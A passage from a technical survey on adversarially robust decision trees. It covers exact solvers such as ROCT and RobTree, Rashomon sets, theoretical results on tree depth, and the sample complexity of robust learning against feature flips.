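One alternative is to evolve whole trees instead of growing them split by split. *Cultivating Archipelago of Forests* (Zychowski et al., 2025) does this in several populations and combines the results into a weighted ensemble. It reports higher robust accuracy than earlier methods on 20 datasets. But an evolutionary search can't prove that it has found the best tree, and an ensemble is harder to read than a single tree.

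### Turning two problems into one

ROCT chooses all the tests and leaf labels of a tree together. This seems much harder than ordinary training because the learner must minimize the errors that remain after an adversary has made the worst change to every example. For neural networks, a common approach is to approximate these worst changes by running attacks during training.

Vos and Verwer prove that trees don't need a separate search for attacks. All inputs in the same leaf receive the same label, so the adversary's only real choice is which of the reachable leaves to use. The task becomes a single minimisation:

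minimise the number of examples that can reach at least one leaf with the wrong label

To hand this to a solver, ROCT describes the tree and the examples with variables:

- Each test has variables for its feature and threshold, and each leaf has one for its label.
- Each pair of an example and a test has two yes/no variables, one for whether the example can go left and one for whether it can go right. Both can be true.
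- Each example has an error variable. The constraints set it to 1 if the example can take every branch on the path to some leaf with the wrong label.

A point can go left if its value minus the radius is at most the threshold, and right if its value plus the radius is above the threshold. In Demirören's two-point example, with the threshold at 0.5, the positive point can go either way, so its error variable is 1. With the threshold at 0.6, each point can go only one way, and both error variables are 0.

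ROCT can check the tests on a path one at a time because the adversary may change every feature by the full radius. Separate checks would not be enough if the radius limited the straight-line distance instead. Suppose an example must change by 0.08 on each of two features to reach a leaf. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary could move it across either threshold alone but not both, because the two changes together have a length of about 0.113.

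Vos and Verwer solve the problem in two ways. One is a mixed-integer linear program, as in the attack of Kantchelian and colleagues. The solver can start from GROOT's tree, which is already a good solution, and then improve it or prove it optimal. The other is MaxSAT, in which some logical statements must hold and the solver satisfies as many of the others as it can. Here the statements about the tree must hold, and each example adds an optional statement that it isn't an error. MaxSAT can't handle a threshold that varies continuously, so this version chooses each threshold from a list. The list and the problem both grow with the number of distinct values in the data.

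### How close the greedy trees were

Vos and Verwer compared six versions of ROCT with GROOT and TREANT on eight datasets. They used the matching bound to choose three radii for each dataset. A single radius for all datasets would have made a poor test. At a radius of 0.1, the adversary has no effect on the bound for cylinder-bands, a dataset about printing faults, while on a dataset of blood donors no model can do better than always predicting the same class.

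Each method had 30 minutes to fit a tree, and cross-validation chose the maximum depth. The integer program that started from GROOT's tree had the highest mean robust accuracy on the test data, at 0.735. The other seven methods ranged from 0.692 to 0.729. The lead over the runner-up is less than half the standard error of either mean, so this is weak evidence that one exact method predicts better than another. When TREANT ran out of time, which happened often, Vos and Verwer gave it the score of a constant prediction.

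The exact solutions also made it possible to measure how good the greedy trees were. With two hours per tree, the MaxSAT solver proved some trees optimal on the training data. All but one of the GROOT trees reached at least 92% of the optimal robust accuracy, and the exception reached about 87%. GROOT can fail on the four-point pattern, but it rarely did that badly on these real datasets.

In some cases, the best tree of depth one or two, with at most three tests, was as robust on the training examples as any classifier could be. This is direct evidence that a small tree can be robust, but only for particular datasets and radii.

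ROCT could prove trees optimal only up to depth two for most datasets, and up to depth four for a few. Vos and Verwer recommend ROCT for datasets with up to a few thousand examples and tens of features.

### Why the two subtrees depend on each other

Fast methods for finding ordinary optimal trees rely on dynamic programming. Once we fix the root test, each example goes either left or right, so we can find the best subtree for each group separately and add their errors. If another combination of tests produces the same group of examples, these methods reuse the stored answer.

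Demirören points out that this fails with an adversary, because the adversary can send an example close to the root threshold to either subtree. The example counts as correct only if both subtrees classify it correctly, and it counts as one error even if both misclassify it.

Suppose examples P and Q can reach both sides, while R can only go left. One left subtree gets only R wrong and another gets P and Q wrong, so the first is better on the left side alone. But if the best right subtree gets P and Q wrong, the whole tree makes three errors (P, Q and R) with the first left subtree and only two (P and Q) with the second. The best left subtree therefore depends on the right one, and a stored answer for the left side alone can be wrong.

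In an ordinary tree, each leaf takes the majority label of its examples. An adversary may be able to move an example to any of several leaves, and the tree gets that example wrong if any of those leaves has the wrong label. So the leaf labels also have to be chosen together.

### Searching trees of depth two

Demirören's RobTree replaces the general-purpose solver with a search designed for this problem. It adapts Quant-BnB, a 2022 method for ordinary optimal trees that doesn't rely on stored answers. RobTree tries all 16 ways to label the four leaves of a depth-two tree and uses several rules to skip some combinations of tests.

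One rule halves the number of thresholds. ROCT considers both ends of each example's range, its value minus the radius and its value plus the radius. Demirören proves that the upper ends are enough. Starting from any threshold, we move it down to the highest upper end that is still at or below it. Examples that could only go left still can only go left. Some examples that could go both ways can now only go right. No example gains a route to a new leaf, so the number of errors can't rise. (If no example lies entirely on the left, we can send everything right.)

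Suppose three examples have the values 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 and the radius is 0.05. Their upper ends are 0.15, 0.35 and 0.65. A threshold at 0.50 can move down to 0.35 without changing any example's route. A tree of depth two has three tests, so halving the choices for each can reduce the number of combinations to an eighth.

A second rule lets the search skip neighbouring thresholds. Moving the threshold from one upper end to the next puts one more example entirely on the left. Only that example can go from wrong to right, so each move removes at most one error. If the best tree with a given threshold makes 40 errors and the search has already found a tree with 30, no tree using any of the next ten thresholds can make fewer than 30.

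RobTree can also discard whole intervals of root thresholds, a technique known as branch and bound. Suppose the root threshold lies between the 200th and the 300th example in order of one feature. Wherever it falls in that interval, the first 200 examples can reach the left subtree and those after the 300th can reach the right one. RobTree ignores the examples in between and finds the fewest errors a single test can make on each outer group. If these are 12 and 20, every tree with a root threshold in the interval makes at least 32 errors. If the search has already found a tree with 30 errors, it can drop the interval. RobTree can safely treat the two sides separately here because the result is only a lower limit.

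Demirören compared RobTree with two versions of ROCT on the same eight datasets and three radii each, with a limit of 30 minutes. These are four of the 24 cases, all at depth two:

| Dataset | Radius | ROCT, MaxSAT | ROCT, integer program | RobTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.39 | 4 s | 376 s | under 1 s |
| Banknotes | 0.09 | 1,354 s | timeout | 6 s |
| Ionosphere | 0.28 | 98 s | timeout | 42 s |
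| Wine | 0.03 | timeout | timeout | 682 s |

RobTree finished all 24 cases, while the MaxSAT version ran out of time in 6 and the integer program in 21. Only the wine dataset, with 6,497 examples, took RobTree more than a minute. The interval rule was less useful on datasets with many features. On the two with more than 30 features, an exhaustive search with the other rules was usually at least as fast.

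A faster solver helped more with proving that a tree was optimal than with finding a better one. The mean robust accuracy on the training data was 0.733 for both RobTree and the MaxSAT version, 0.730 for the integer program and 0.709 for GROOT. In three of its six timeouts, the MaxSAT solver had already found an optimal tree but couldn't prove it was optimal. RobTree's search could extend to depth three, but Demirören tested only depth two, so the results don't show whether it would remain practical for larger trees.

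### The best small tree may still be poor

An optimality proof compares a tree only with others of the same depth, so an optimal tree can still be inaccurate. On the parity of three features, for example, every tree of depth two classifies only half of the eight points correctly. A solver would prove such a tree optimal, although a tree of depth three classifies all eight correctly at every radius below 1. Comparing the depth-two tree with the matching bound would reveal the problem, because the bound allows a robust accuracy of 1.

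The next table gives the robust accuracy of GROOT and RobTree at the middle radius for each dataset. The second column is the share of the more common label in the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Common label | GROOT, training | RobTree, training | GROOT, test | RobTree, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 0.555 | 0.664 | 0.720 | 0.669 | 0.724 |
| Blood donors | 0.762 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.780 |
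| Breast cancer | 0.650 | 0.766 | 0.810 | 0.781 | 0.818 |
| Cylinder-bands | 0.643 | 0.688 | 0.701 | 0.750 | 0.679 |
| Diabetes | 0.651 | 0.625 | 0.668 | 0.682 | 0.656 |
| Haberman (cancer survival) | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.758 | 0.710 | 0.790 |
| Ionosphere | 0.641 | 0.764 | 0.764 | 0.817 | 0.817 |
| Wine | 0.633 | 0.586 | 0.658 | 0.599 | 0.662 |

On banknotes and breast cancer, a tree with three tests does far better than a constant answer. On blood donors, diabetes, haberman and wine, even the best tree beats a constant answer by less than three points on the training data. GROOT's trees do worse than a constant answer on diabetes and wine. The exact method can't do worse, because a constant answer is one of the trees it searches over.

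On the diabetes test data, RobTree's tree had a robust accuracy of 0.714 at a radius of 0.05. The 2021 algorithm, BBM-RS, trained with a shift of 0.05 and using about two tests, had an ordinary accuracy of 0.65 on diabetes, and its robust accuracy cannot be higher than that. The size of the gap is uncertain because the experiments used different test sets, and RobTree's contained only about 154 patients. But the gap suggests that BBM-RS failed on diabetes because of its method, not because of the limit on size.

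### New examples

The proof of optimality also covers only the training examples. On the test data, RobTree's tree was more robust than GROOT's in 13 of the 24 cases, equally robust in 4 and less robust in 7. RobTree averaged 0.730 and GROOT 0.715. The MaxSAT version of ROCT had the highest average, 0.734, although it missed the training optimum in three cases.

The test sets are small, which explains some of the reversals. On cylinder-bands, GROOT's seven-point lead is four examples out of 56.

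Several trees can also share the best training score but behave differently on new data, so a proof of optimality is no reason to prefer one of them over the others. On the blood donor data at a radius of 0.01, RobTree and Demirören's exhaustive search each found a tree with the optimal training score of 0.786. On the test data, one tree had a robust accuracy of 0.693 and the other 0.740.

Threshold placement is one likely source of such differences. In the example with values of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, RobTree would put the threshold at 0.35, where the adversary's reach ends, so a new example at 0.32 could cross it. A threshold at 0.45 has the same training score, and that example could not cross it. Vos and Verwer move ROCT's thresholds after the search to leave as much room as possible on both sides, and Demirören suggests a similar step as future work.

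### Choosing among many good trees

We can list every small tree that is nearly as accurate as the best and choose among them, instead of computing only the best one. Researchers call this list the Rashomon set. Hsu and colleagues studied it for sparse trees, scoring each tree by its training error plus a penalty for size. The tolerance, which is how much worse than the best score a tree's score may be, is typically one to three percentage points.

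They generated every altered example within the adversary's limit that the optimal tree misclassified, then tested the other trees in the set on those examples. Some still classified most of them correctly. The trees that did best were those whose predictions on unaltered examples differed most from the optimal tree's.

This can work only if a tree disagrees with the optimal tree on some of the altered examples. If the attack makes the optimal tree misclassify 80% of the altered examples, a tree that disagrees with it on only 10% of them must misclassify at least 70%. But disagreement isn't enough, because a tree can also disagree on examples that the optimal tree still gets right.

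This form of robustness is weaker than robust accuracy, because the altered examples target the optimal tree, and an adversary who knows another tree is in use can attack that one instead. Hsu and colleagues therefore propose switching to a different tree after an attack, which they call reactive robustness. They argue that attacks that fool several trees at once take a lot of computation to find and may not exist for a varied set of trees. Their experiments support this for decision trees.

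In tests with 100 training examples and up to 200 published trees, an attacker could reconstruct the training data more accurately as the number of trees grew. Trees that differed more from one another revealed more, so the variety that helps against other attacks also harms privacy.

The set itself is stable when the training data change a little. Replacing K of n examples changes any tree's error rate by at most K/n. A tree's error rate can rise by that much while the lowest error rate falls by the same amount, so the gap between them widens by at most 2K/n. If 20 of 1,000 examples change, every tree that was within three percentage points of the best is still within seven.

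In an earlier paper, *The Rashomon Set Has It All*, Hsu, Cao and colleagues looked for single trees that do well on criteria such as fairness, privacy and robustness. They report that the Rashomon set almost always contains a tree that matches or beats methods designed for one of these criteria. This finding and the later theorem that single-feature rule lists are fragile on balanced data can both be true, because a tree can match the best specialised method and still score poorly if all the specialised methods do.

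One could look for a robust tree by listing the set, calculating each tree's exact robust accuracy and keeping the best. The set contains only trees whose ordinary accuracy is within the tolerance, so this method can miss the most robust tree. In the six-point example used for the robust splitting rule, the robust tree gets one point wrong and CART's tree gets none wrong, so a tolerance of three percentage points would exclude the robust tree. ROCT would find that tree, or one equally robust, because it maximises robust accuracy directly. Listing the set therefore suits users who can't give up much ordinary accuracy.

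Listing all the trees also takes a lot of time and memory. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) presents a method up to 100 times faster than earlier ones, but *Efficient Rashomon Set Approximation for Decision Trees* (2026) still describes the memory needed as immense and approximates the set instead. An approximate list may leave out the most robust tree within the tolerance, so choosing from it no longer guarantees finding that tree.

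## Theory beyond the margin assumption: when small trees exist and when robust learning is possible

Moshkovitz and colleagues hoped their method would lead to proofs that need weaker assumptions than a margin. Theorists have since made separate progress on tree size and robust learning. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) worked out when a tree of limited depth can match a given rule. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) began a line of work on how much data a learner needs when an adversary can flip yes/no features. No theorem from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine the two, although one may exist under different terminology.

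### Three cases for the depth of a tree

Bressan and colleagues consider a target, the rule that gives every input its true label, and trees built from a class of simple tests. They ask how deep such a tree must be to disagree with the target on at most a fraction ε of the inputs, whatever their distribution.

The main theorem requires the tests to have bounded VC dimension, which means there is a limit on how many points they can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3. They can divide the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but for any four points some division is impossible. For example, no line separates one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

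For any target and any such class, exactly one of three cases holds:

- On some distribution, trees cannot get below a certain error, however deep they are.
- Trees can reach every accuracy on every distribution, but no function of ε limits the depth they need on all distributions.
- One depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy.

The necessary depth therefore either stays below a constant or has no general limit. It cannot grow slowly as accuracy increases, for instance in proportion to log(1/ε).

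Bressan and colleagues illustrate the cases with a ball, which in the plane is a disc. Suppose the inputs inside a disc of radius 1 are positive, the rest are negative, and every test is a vertical line. Then every tree gives the same label to the centre and to a point directly above it outside the disc. If each of these two points has probability 1/2, every tree has an error of at least 1/2.

If the tests can be any straight lines, trees can approximate the disc as closely as we like. But as the inputs concentrate in a thinner ring around the circle, the approximation needs more lines, so no single depth works for all distributions.

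Now suppose that no inputs lie between radius 1 and radius 1.1. A regular octagon fits into this gap, so a tree that checks its sides one after another makes no errors and needs at most eight tests, however the inputs are distributed. For a gap of 0.01, 23 tests are enough.

Threshold tests behave similarly. The 2021 example, with groups of points along a diagonal, shows that no fixed depth is enough for the target "the two features add up to at least zero". If the data have a margin and a limited range, though, the grid tree has a fixed depth and makes no errors.

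Even when trees of one fixed depth can reach every accuracy, different accuracies may need different trees. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers, only 0 is positive, and each test asks whether the input lies between 1 and some number N. If 0 has probability 1/2 and each x ≥ 1 has probability 2^−(x+1), the depth-1 tree that uses the test with N = 7 has error 1/256. A larger N gives a smaller error, but no finite tree of these tests has zero error.

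### Why no other case is possible

The proof depends on whether trees of some fixed depth D can beat guessing on every distribution by a fixed amount g.

Suppose they cannot. Then for every depth there is a distribution on which no tree of that depth is right with probability 1/2 + g. Any proposed limit on depth fails on a mixture of such distributions with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For each n, we choose the nth distribution so that no tree within the depth limit for total error 2^−n·(1/2 − g) is right on it with probability 1/2 + g. A tree with at most that total error on the mixture has error at most 1/2 − g on the nth distribution, so it must be deeper than the limit.

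If trees of depth D do beat guessing everywhere, Bressan and colleagues combine them into a single tree.

1. Take a finite set of inputs. For every weighting of these inputs, some tree of depth D is right on at least 1/2 + g of the weight. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is then one random mixture of trees that is right about each input with probability at least 1/2 + g.
2. Draw r trees from the mixture and let them vote. Because the VC dimension is bounded, a fixed number r is enough for some draw to represent the mixture well on all inputs at once, however many inputs there are. This is called uniform convergence. The majority vote of those r trees is right about every input in the set.
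3. Turn the vote into one tree by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every new leaf, and so on. The result has a depth of at most rD.
4. Choose the finite set to be a large random sample from the distribution. By uniform convergence again, every tree of depth rD has nearly the same error on the distribution as on the sample. The combined tree makes no errors on the sample, so its error on the distribution is at most ε.

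A smaller ε requires a larger sample in step 4, but not a deeper tree.

### What this adds for data with a margin

The single-feature theorem implies that data with margin γ meet the condition with D = 1 and g = γ/2. The same depth is therefore enough for every level of accuracy, and the factor log(1/ε) disappears. But this depth depends on the number of features, unlike the 2021 bound for trees.

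Suppose there are 900 features, each −1 or 1, with equal weights and a margin of 1/3. A path may test 600 of them and find 300 of each value. If the remaining 300 features are all 1, the average is 1/3 and the label is positive. If they are all −1, the label is negative. A tree that is never wrong therefore needs a path with more than 600 tests. Testing all 900 features is enough, so the constant lies between 601 and 900.

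If we accept some errors, another theorem in the same paper gives a limit without the number of features. It bounds the depth by

D·ln(1/(2ε))/(2g²)

up to rounding. For a margin of 1/3 and an error of 10%, this gives a depth of 29, which allows about 540 million tests. That is still unreadable, but the bound from Kearns and Mansour was 10¹¹⁵² tests. The improvement comes from a variant of their method that splits every leaf in each round and lowers the total square-root score by a share of at least 2g² each time.

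The theorem also covers targets without a margin, such as the parity of two features, which needs only depth two. The parity of 20 features needs depth 20, and its tree has more than a million tests. So although the theorem separates targets that have some fixed depth from those that have none, a target with a fixed depth may still need a tree too large to read.

Bressan and colleagues do not address how much data and computation it takes to find an accurate tree. Their minimax step proves that a suitable mixture exists but gives no efficient way to find it. They do not consider robustness either. The eight-sided polygon touches the disc at eight points, and an arbitrarily small move outwards from one of these points changes a positive example's predicted label, even though the nearest negative example is 0.1 away. A polygon with 17 sides can stay at least 0.04 away from both classes, so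 in this example robustness takes nine more tests.

### Two definitions of robust error

Gourdeau and colleagues study inputs with d yes/no features, of which an adversary may flip up to b. If c is the true rule and h the learned classifier, they define the robust error as

Pr[for some z within b flips of x, h(z) ≠ c(z)]

This is the exact-in-the-ball definition, while robust accuracy compares h(z) with c(x), the original label.

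Suppose a bank accepts an application only if it includes proof of identity, address and income, and all eight combinations of documents are equally likely. The table compares the true rule with a classifier that always refuses, when an adversary can flip one feature.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Always gives the original label | Always gives the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
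| Always refuse | 7/8 | 7/8 | 1/2 |

One flip changes the true rule's answer for half of all applications, those with two or three of the documents. A classifier that ignores the documents therefore has higher robust accuracy than the true rule. In *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) proves that this happens for every rule of the form "all of these features must be yes" when all inputs are equally likely and the adversary can flip one feature.

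If the adversary can change everything, only a constant classifier has perfect robust accuracy, while under the exact definition only the true rule has zero error. However, the exact definition is harder to use in practice, because calculating the error on an example requires the true labels of all the altered inputs, and a dataset rarely contains them. Robust accuracy requires only the example's own label.

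The two definitions agree when no perturbation available to the adversary changes the true label. If the data have margin γ and the true rule is the sign of w·x, this holds at any radius below γ, so the BBM-RS guarantee holds under both definitions.

### Learning is impossible without an assumption about the distribution

Gourdeau and colleagues prove that under the exact definition, a single flip can defeat every learner on some distribution. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, and the label equals one of them. No amount of data reveals which one. If the adversary flips one of the two features, the two possible rules give different answers, so any prediction is wrong under one of them. The classifier's robust error is therefore at least 1/2 for at least one of the two rules. With a similar argument, they show that no class of rules can be robustly learned from a polynomial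 number of examples on every distribution, except trivial classes, which contain either one rule or two rules that disagree on every input.

By contrast, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that any class of bounded VC dimension can be learned robustly, but their bound on the number of examples was exponential in that dimension. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) makes the bound linear by using bagging, which trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning.

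There is no contradiction, because these learners only have to come close to the best robust accuracy that the class allows. With the two equal features and equally common classes, that best accuracy is only 1/2, because one flip in each can turn a positive and a negative example into the same input. The 2026 results also concern the amount of data, not the size of the classifier, so a robust classifier may be a vote of many trees rather than one small tree.

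### How much data each extra flip costs

Gourdeau and colleagues assume that the distribution is log-Lipschitz to make learning possible under the exact definition. If two inputs differ in only one feature, a log-Lipschitz distribution makes neither more than α times as likely as the other. With α = 1, all inputs are equally likely. With α = 3, each feature is "yes" between 25% and 75% of the time, and the features may depend on each other to a limited extent.

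Every combination of features must therefore be possible, which excludes many real datasets. For example, in the recidivism data from the 2021 experiments, nobody can be under 21 but not under 23. The log-Lipschitz assumption is also almost the opposite of a margin assumption, which keeps examples away from the boundary between the classes. Under a log-Lipschitz distribution, there are examples on both sides of the boundary that differ in only one feature.

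Even when all inputs are equally likely, the data needed grow exponentially with the number of flips, b. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) proves this for conjunctions, which are rules that require every feature in a given set to be yes. For any constant κ below 2, a learner needs at least 2^(κb) examples once b is large enough.

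For example, suppose b = 10 and there are two possible rules, each requiring 20 features, with no features in common. A random input satisfies a given rule with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. In a sample of 100,000 inputs, there is an 83% chance that none satisfies either rule, so the learner cannot tell them apart. Always answering "no" is almost perfectly accurate on random inputs. But 59% of inputs already have at least ten of the 20 required features, and the adversary can supply the rest, making "no" the wrong answer.

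If b is log₂ d, then 2^(2b) is d², which is still a manageable number of examples. If b grows faster than log d, that number grows faster than any polynomial in d. The 2019 paper shows that conjunctions can be learned robustly against up to order log d flips under log-Lipschitz distributions. The reason depends on the length of the conjunction. If it is short, any difference between the learned conjunction and the true one shows up often in the data, so the learner finds the true one exactly. If it has 100 conditions, a random input typically fails about 50 of them, and ten flips cannot make that input satisfy them all.

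Even a learner who can ask for the true labels of inputs near its examples may need exponentially many examples or questions. Gourdeau shows that for conjunctions that may require some features to be "no", such a learner needs at least 2^b examples or 2^(b−1) questions. With stronger help from an expert who can check the classifier within b flips of an example and return any mistake, learning becomes possible without an assumption about the distribution, though the number of checks depends on the class of rules.

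### Decision lists and trees

Decision lists, also called rule lists, are trees that branch to one side only. The 2022 paper proves that if each condition involves at most k features, a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn robustly against log d flips under log-Lipschitz distributions. The method runs an ordinary learner until its error is so small that the adversary can reach few of the inputs where the learned and true lists disagree.

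The bound is polynomial in 1/ε, but the exponent is very large, of order 8^k·(1 + α)^(2k²). With equally likely inputs and two features per condition, it is 16,384, up to a constant factor. Gourdeau and colleagues suggest that a learner that accounts for robustness directly might need less data.

Hsu and colleagues proved that lists with one feature per rule are fragile on balanced data. Their result is compatible with the positive result because they use a different definition of robustness. For example, a list might answer "no" if feature 1 is yes, and otherwise answer "yes" if feature 2 is yes. Whenever feature 2 is yes, flipping feature 1 changes the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, feature 2 is yes for half of them, so the true list has a robust accuracy of at most 1/2, although its exact robust error is zero.

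For general trees, Gourdeau proves that if two trees have m nodes in total and their ordinary disagreement is below a certain polynomial in 1/m, 1/d and ε, then their robust disagreement under log d flips is below ε. A smaller tree therefore needs less ordinary accuracy for the same robustness. But when all inputs are equally likely, m = 20 and ε = 0.1, the proof requires an ordinary disagreement below about 10⁻⁵¹. Two trees with 20 nodes in total test at most 20 features, so if they differ at all, they differ on at least about one input in a million. At this size, the theorem therefore applies only to trees that compute the same rule. Gourdeau also notes that nobody knows whether general decision trees can be learned efficiently, even without an adversary.

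### Small trees and robust learning together

Rules with small trees are not necessarily the easiest to learn robustly under the exact definition. The table compares tree size with the number of flips a learner can withstand given a polynomial amount of data. The result for majority assumes that all inputs are equally likely, while the other results hold for any log-Lipschitz distribution.

| True rule on d features | Tests in the smallest tree | Flips |
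|---|---|---|
| Conjunction of m features | m | order log d |
| List of m single-feature rules | at most m | order log d |
| Majority of all d features | exponential in d | d |
| Parity of all d features | 2^d − 1 | d |

Parity needs the largest decision tree, but it can be learned robustly no matter how many input bits an adversary flips. When all inputs are equally likely, two different parities disagree on half of them, so the learner soon identifies the right one exactly and leaves the adversary no errors to exploit. Two long conjunctions can agree on almost every input, yet an adversary may still be able to flip bits to reach an input where they differ.

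Part of the 2024 argument carries over to robust accuracy on a fixed set of n training examples. Suppose that for every weighting of the examples, some tree of depth D is robustly right on at least 1/2 + g of the weight. The minimax theorem then implies that some random mixture of depth-D trees is robustly right about each example with probability at least 1/2 + g. The same calculation as for Boost-by-Majority shows that a majority vote of slightly more than ln(n)/(2g²) of these trees can be robustly right about all n examples.

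This condition is weaker than a margin. Data with margin γ satisfy it with D = 1 at any radius below γ, and the parity of two features satisfies it with D = 2 although it has no margin. But for 1,000 examples and g = 1/6, the argument gives a vote of 125 trees, which is far too many to read, and its guarantee covers only the training examples. Exact solvers such as ROCT and RobTree could search for the individual depth-two trees if they weighted each example.
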